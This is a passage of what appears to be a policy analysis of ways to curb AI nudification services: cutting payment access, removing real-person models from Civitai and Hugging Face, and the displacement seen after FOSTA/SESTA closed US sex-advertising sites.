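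Payment firms can make a service less profitable without taking it offline. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review research on cutting off money to problematic sites and conclude that this has had a limited deterrent effect, because the sites find other income. Civitai, for example, turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors withdrew. But paying in cryptocurrency is an obstacle for a customer who has never used it. Ben might give up at that point, while someone who already pays for custom images would probably continue. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers a nudification service loses when it can no longer accept cards.

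Developer platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face can remove the models themselves. After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to Ding and colleagues. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 variants tagged "celebrity" on Civitai a few months earlier, so the re-uploads amount to roughly 15 per cent of that number. The archive linked on 4chan also kept copies, so the other 85 per cent did not necessarily disappear, but people searching the two largest repositories would probably have found far fewer.

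The American experience with sex advertising suggests that researchers should keep counting for at least several months after a site closes, and should include foreign sites. In 2018 Congress passed two bills against online sex trafficking, known as FOSTA and SESTA, and within two weeks two large sites for sex advertising had closed. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found that advertisements on and visits to sites outside American jurisdiction rose significantly within months. Sex advertising differs from image abuse in many ways, though, and sellers who depend on it for income have a stronger reason to move to another site than a student who wants a fake picture.
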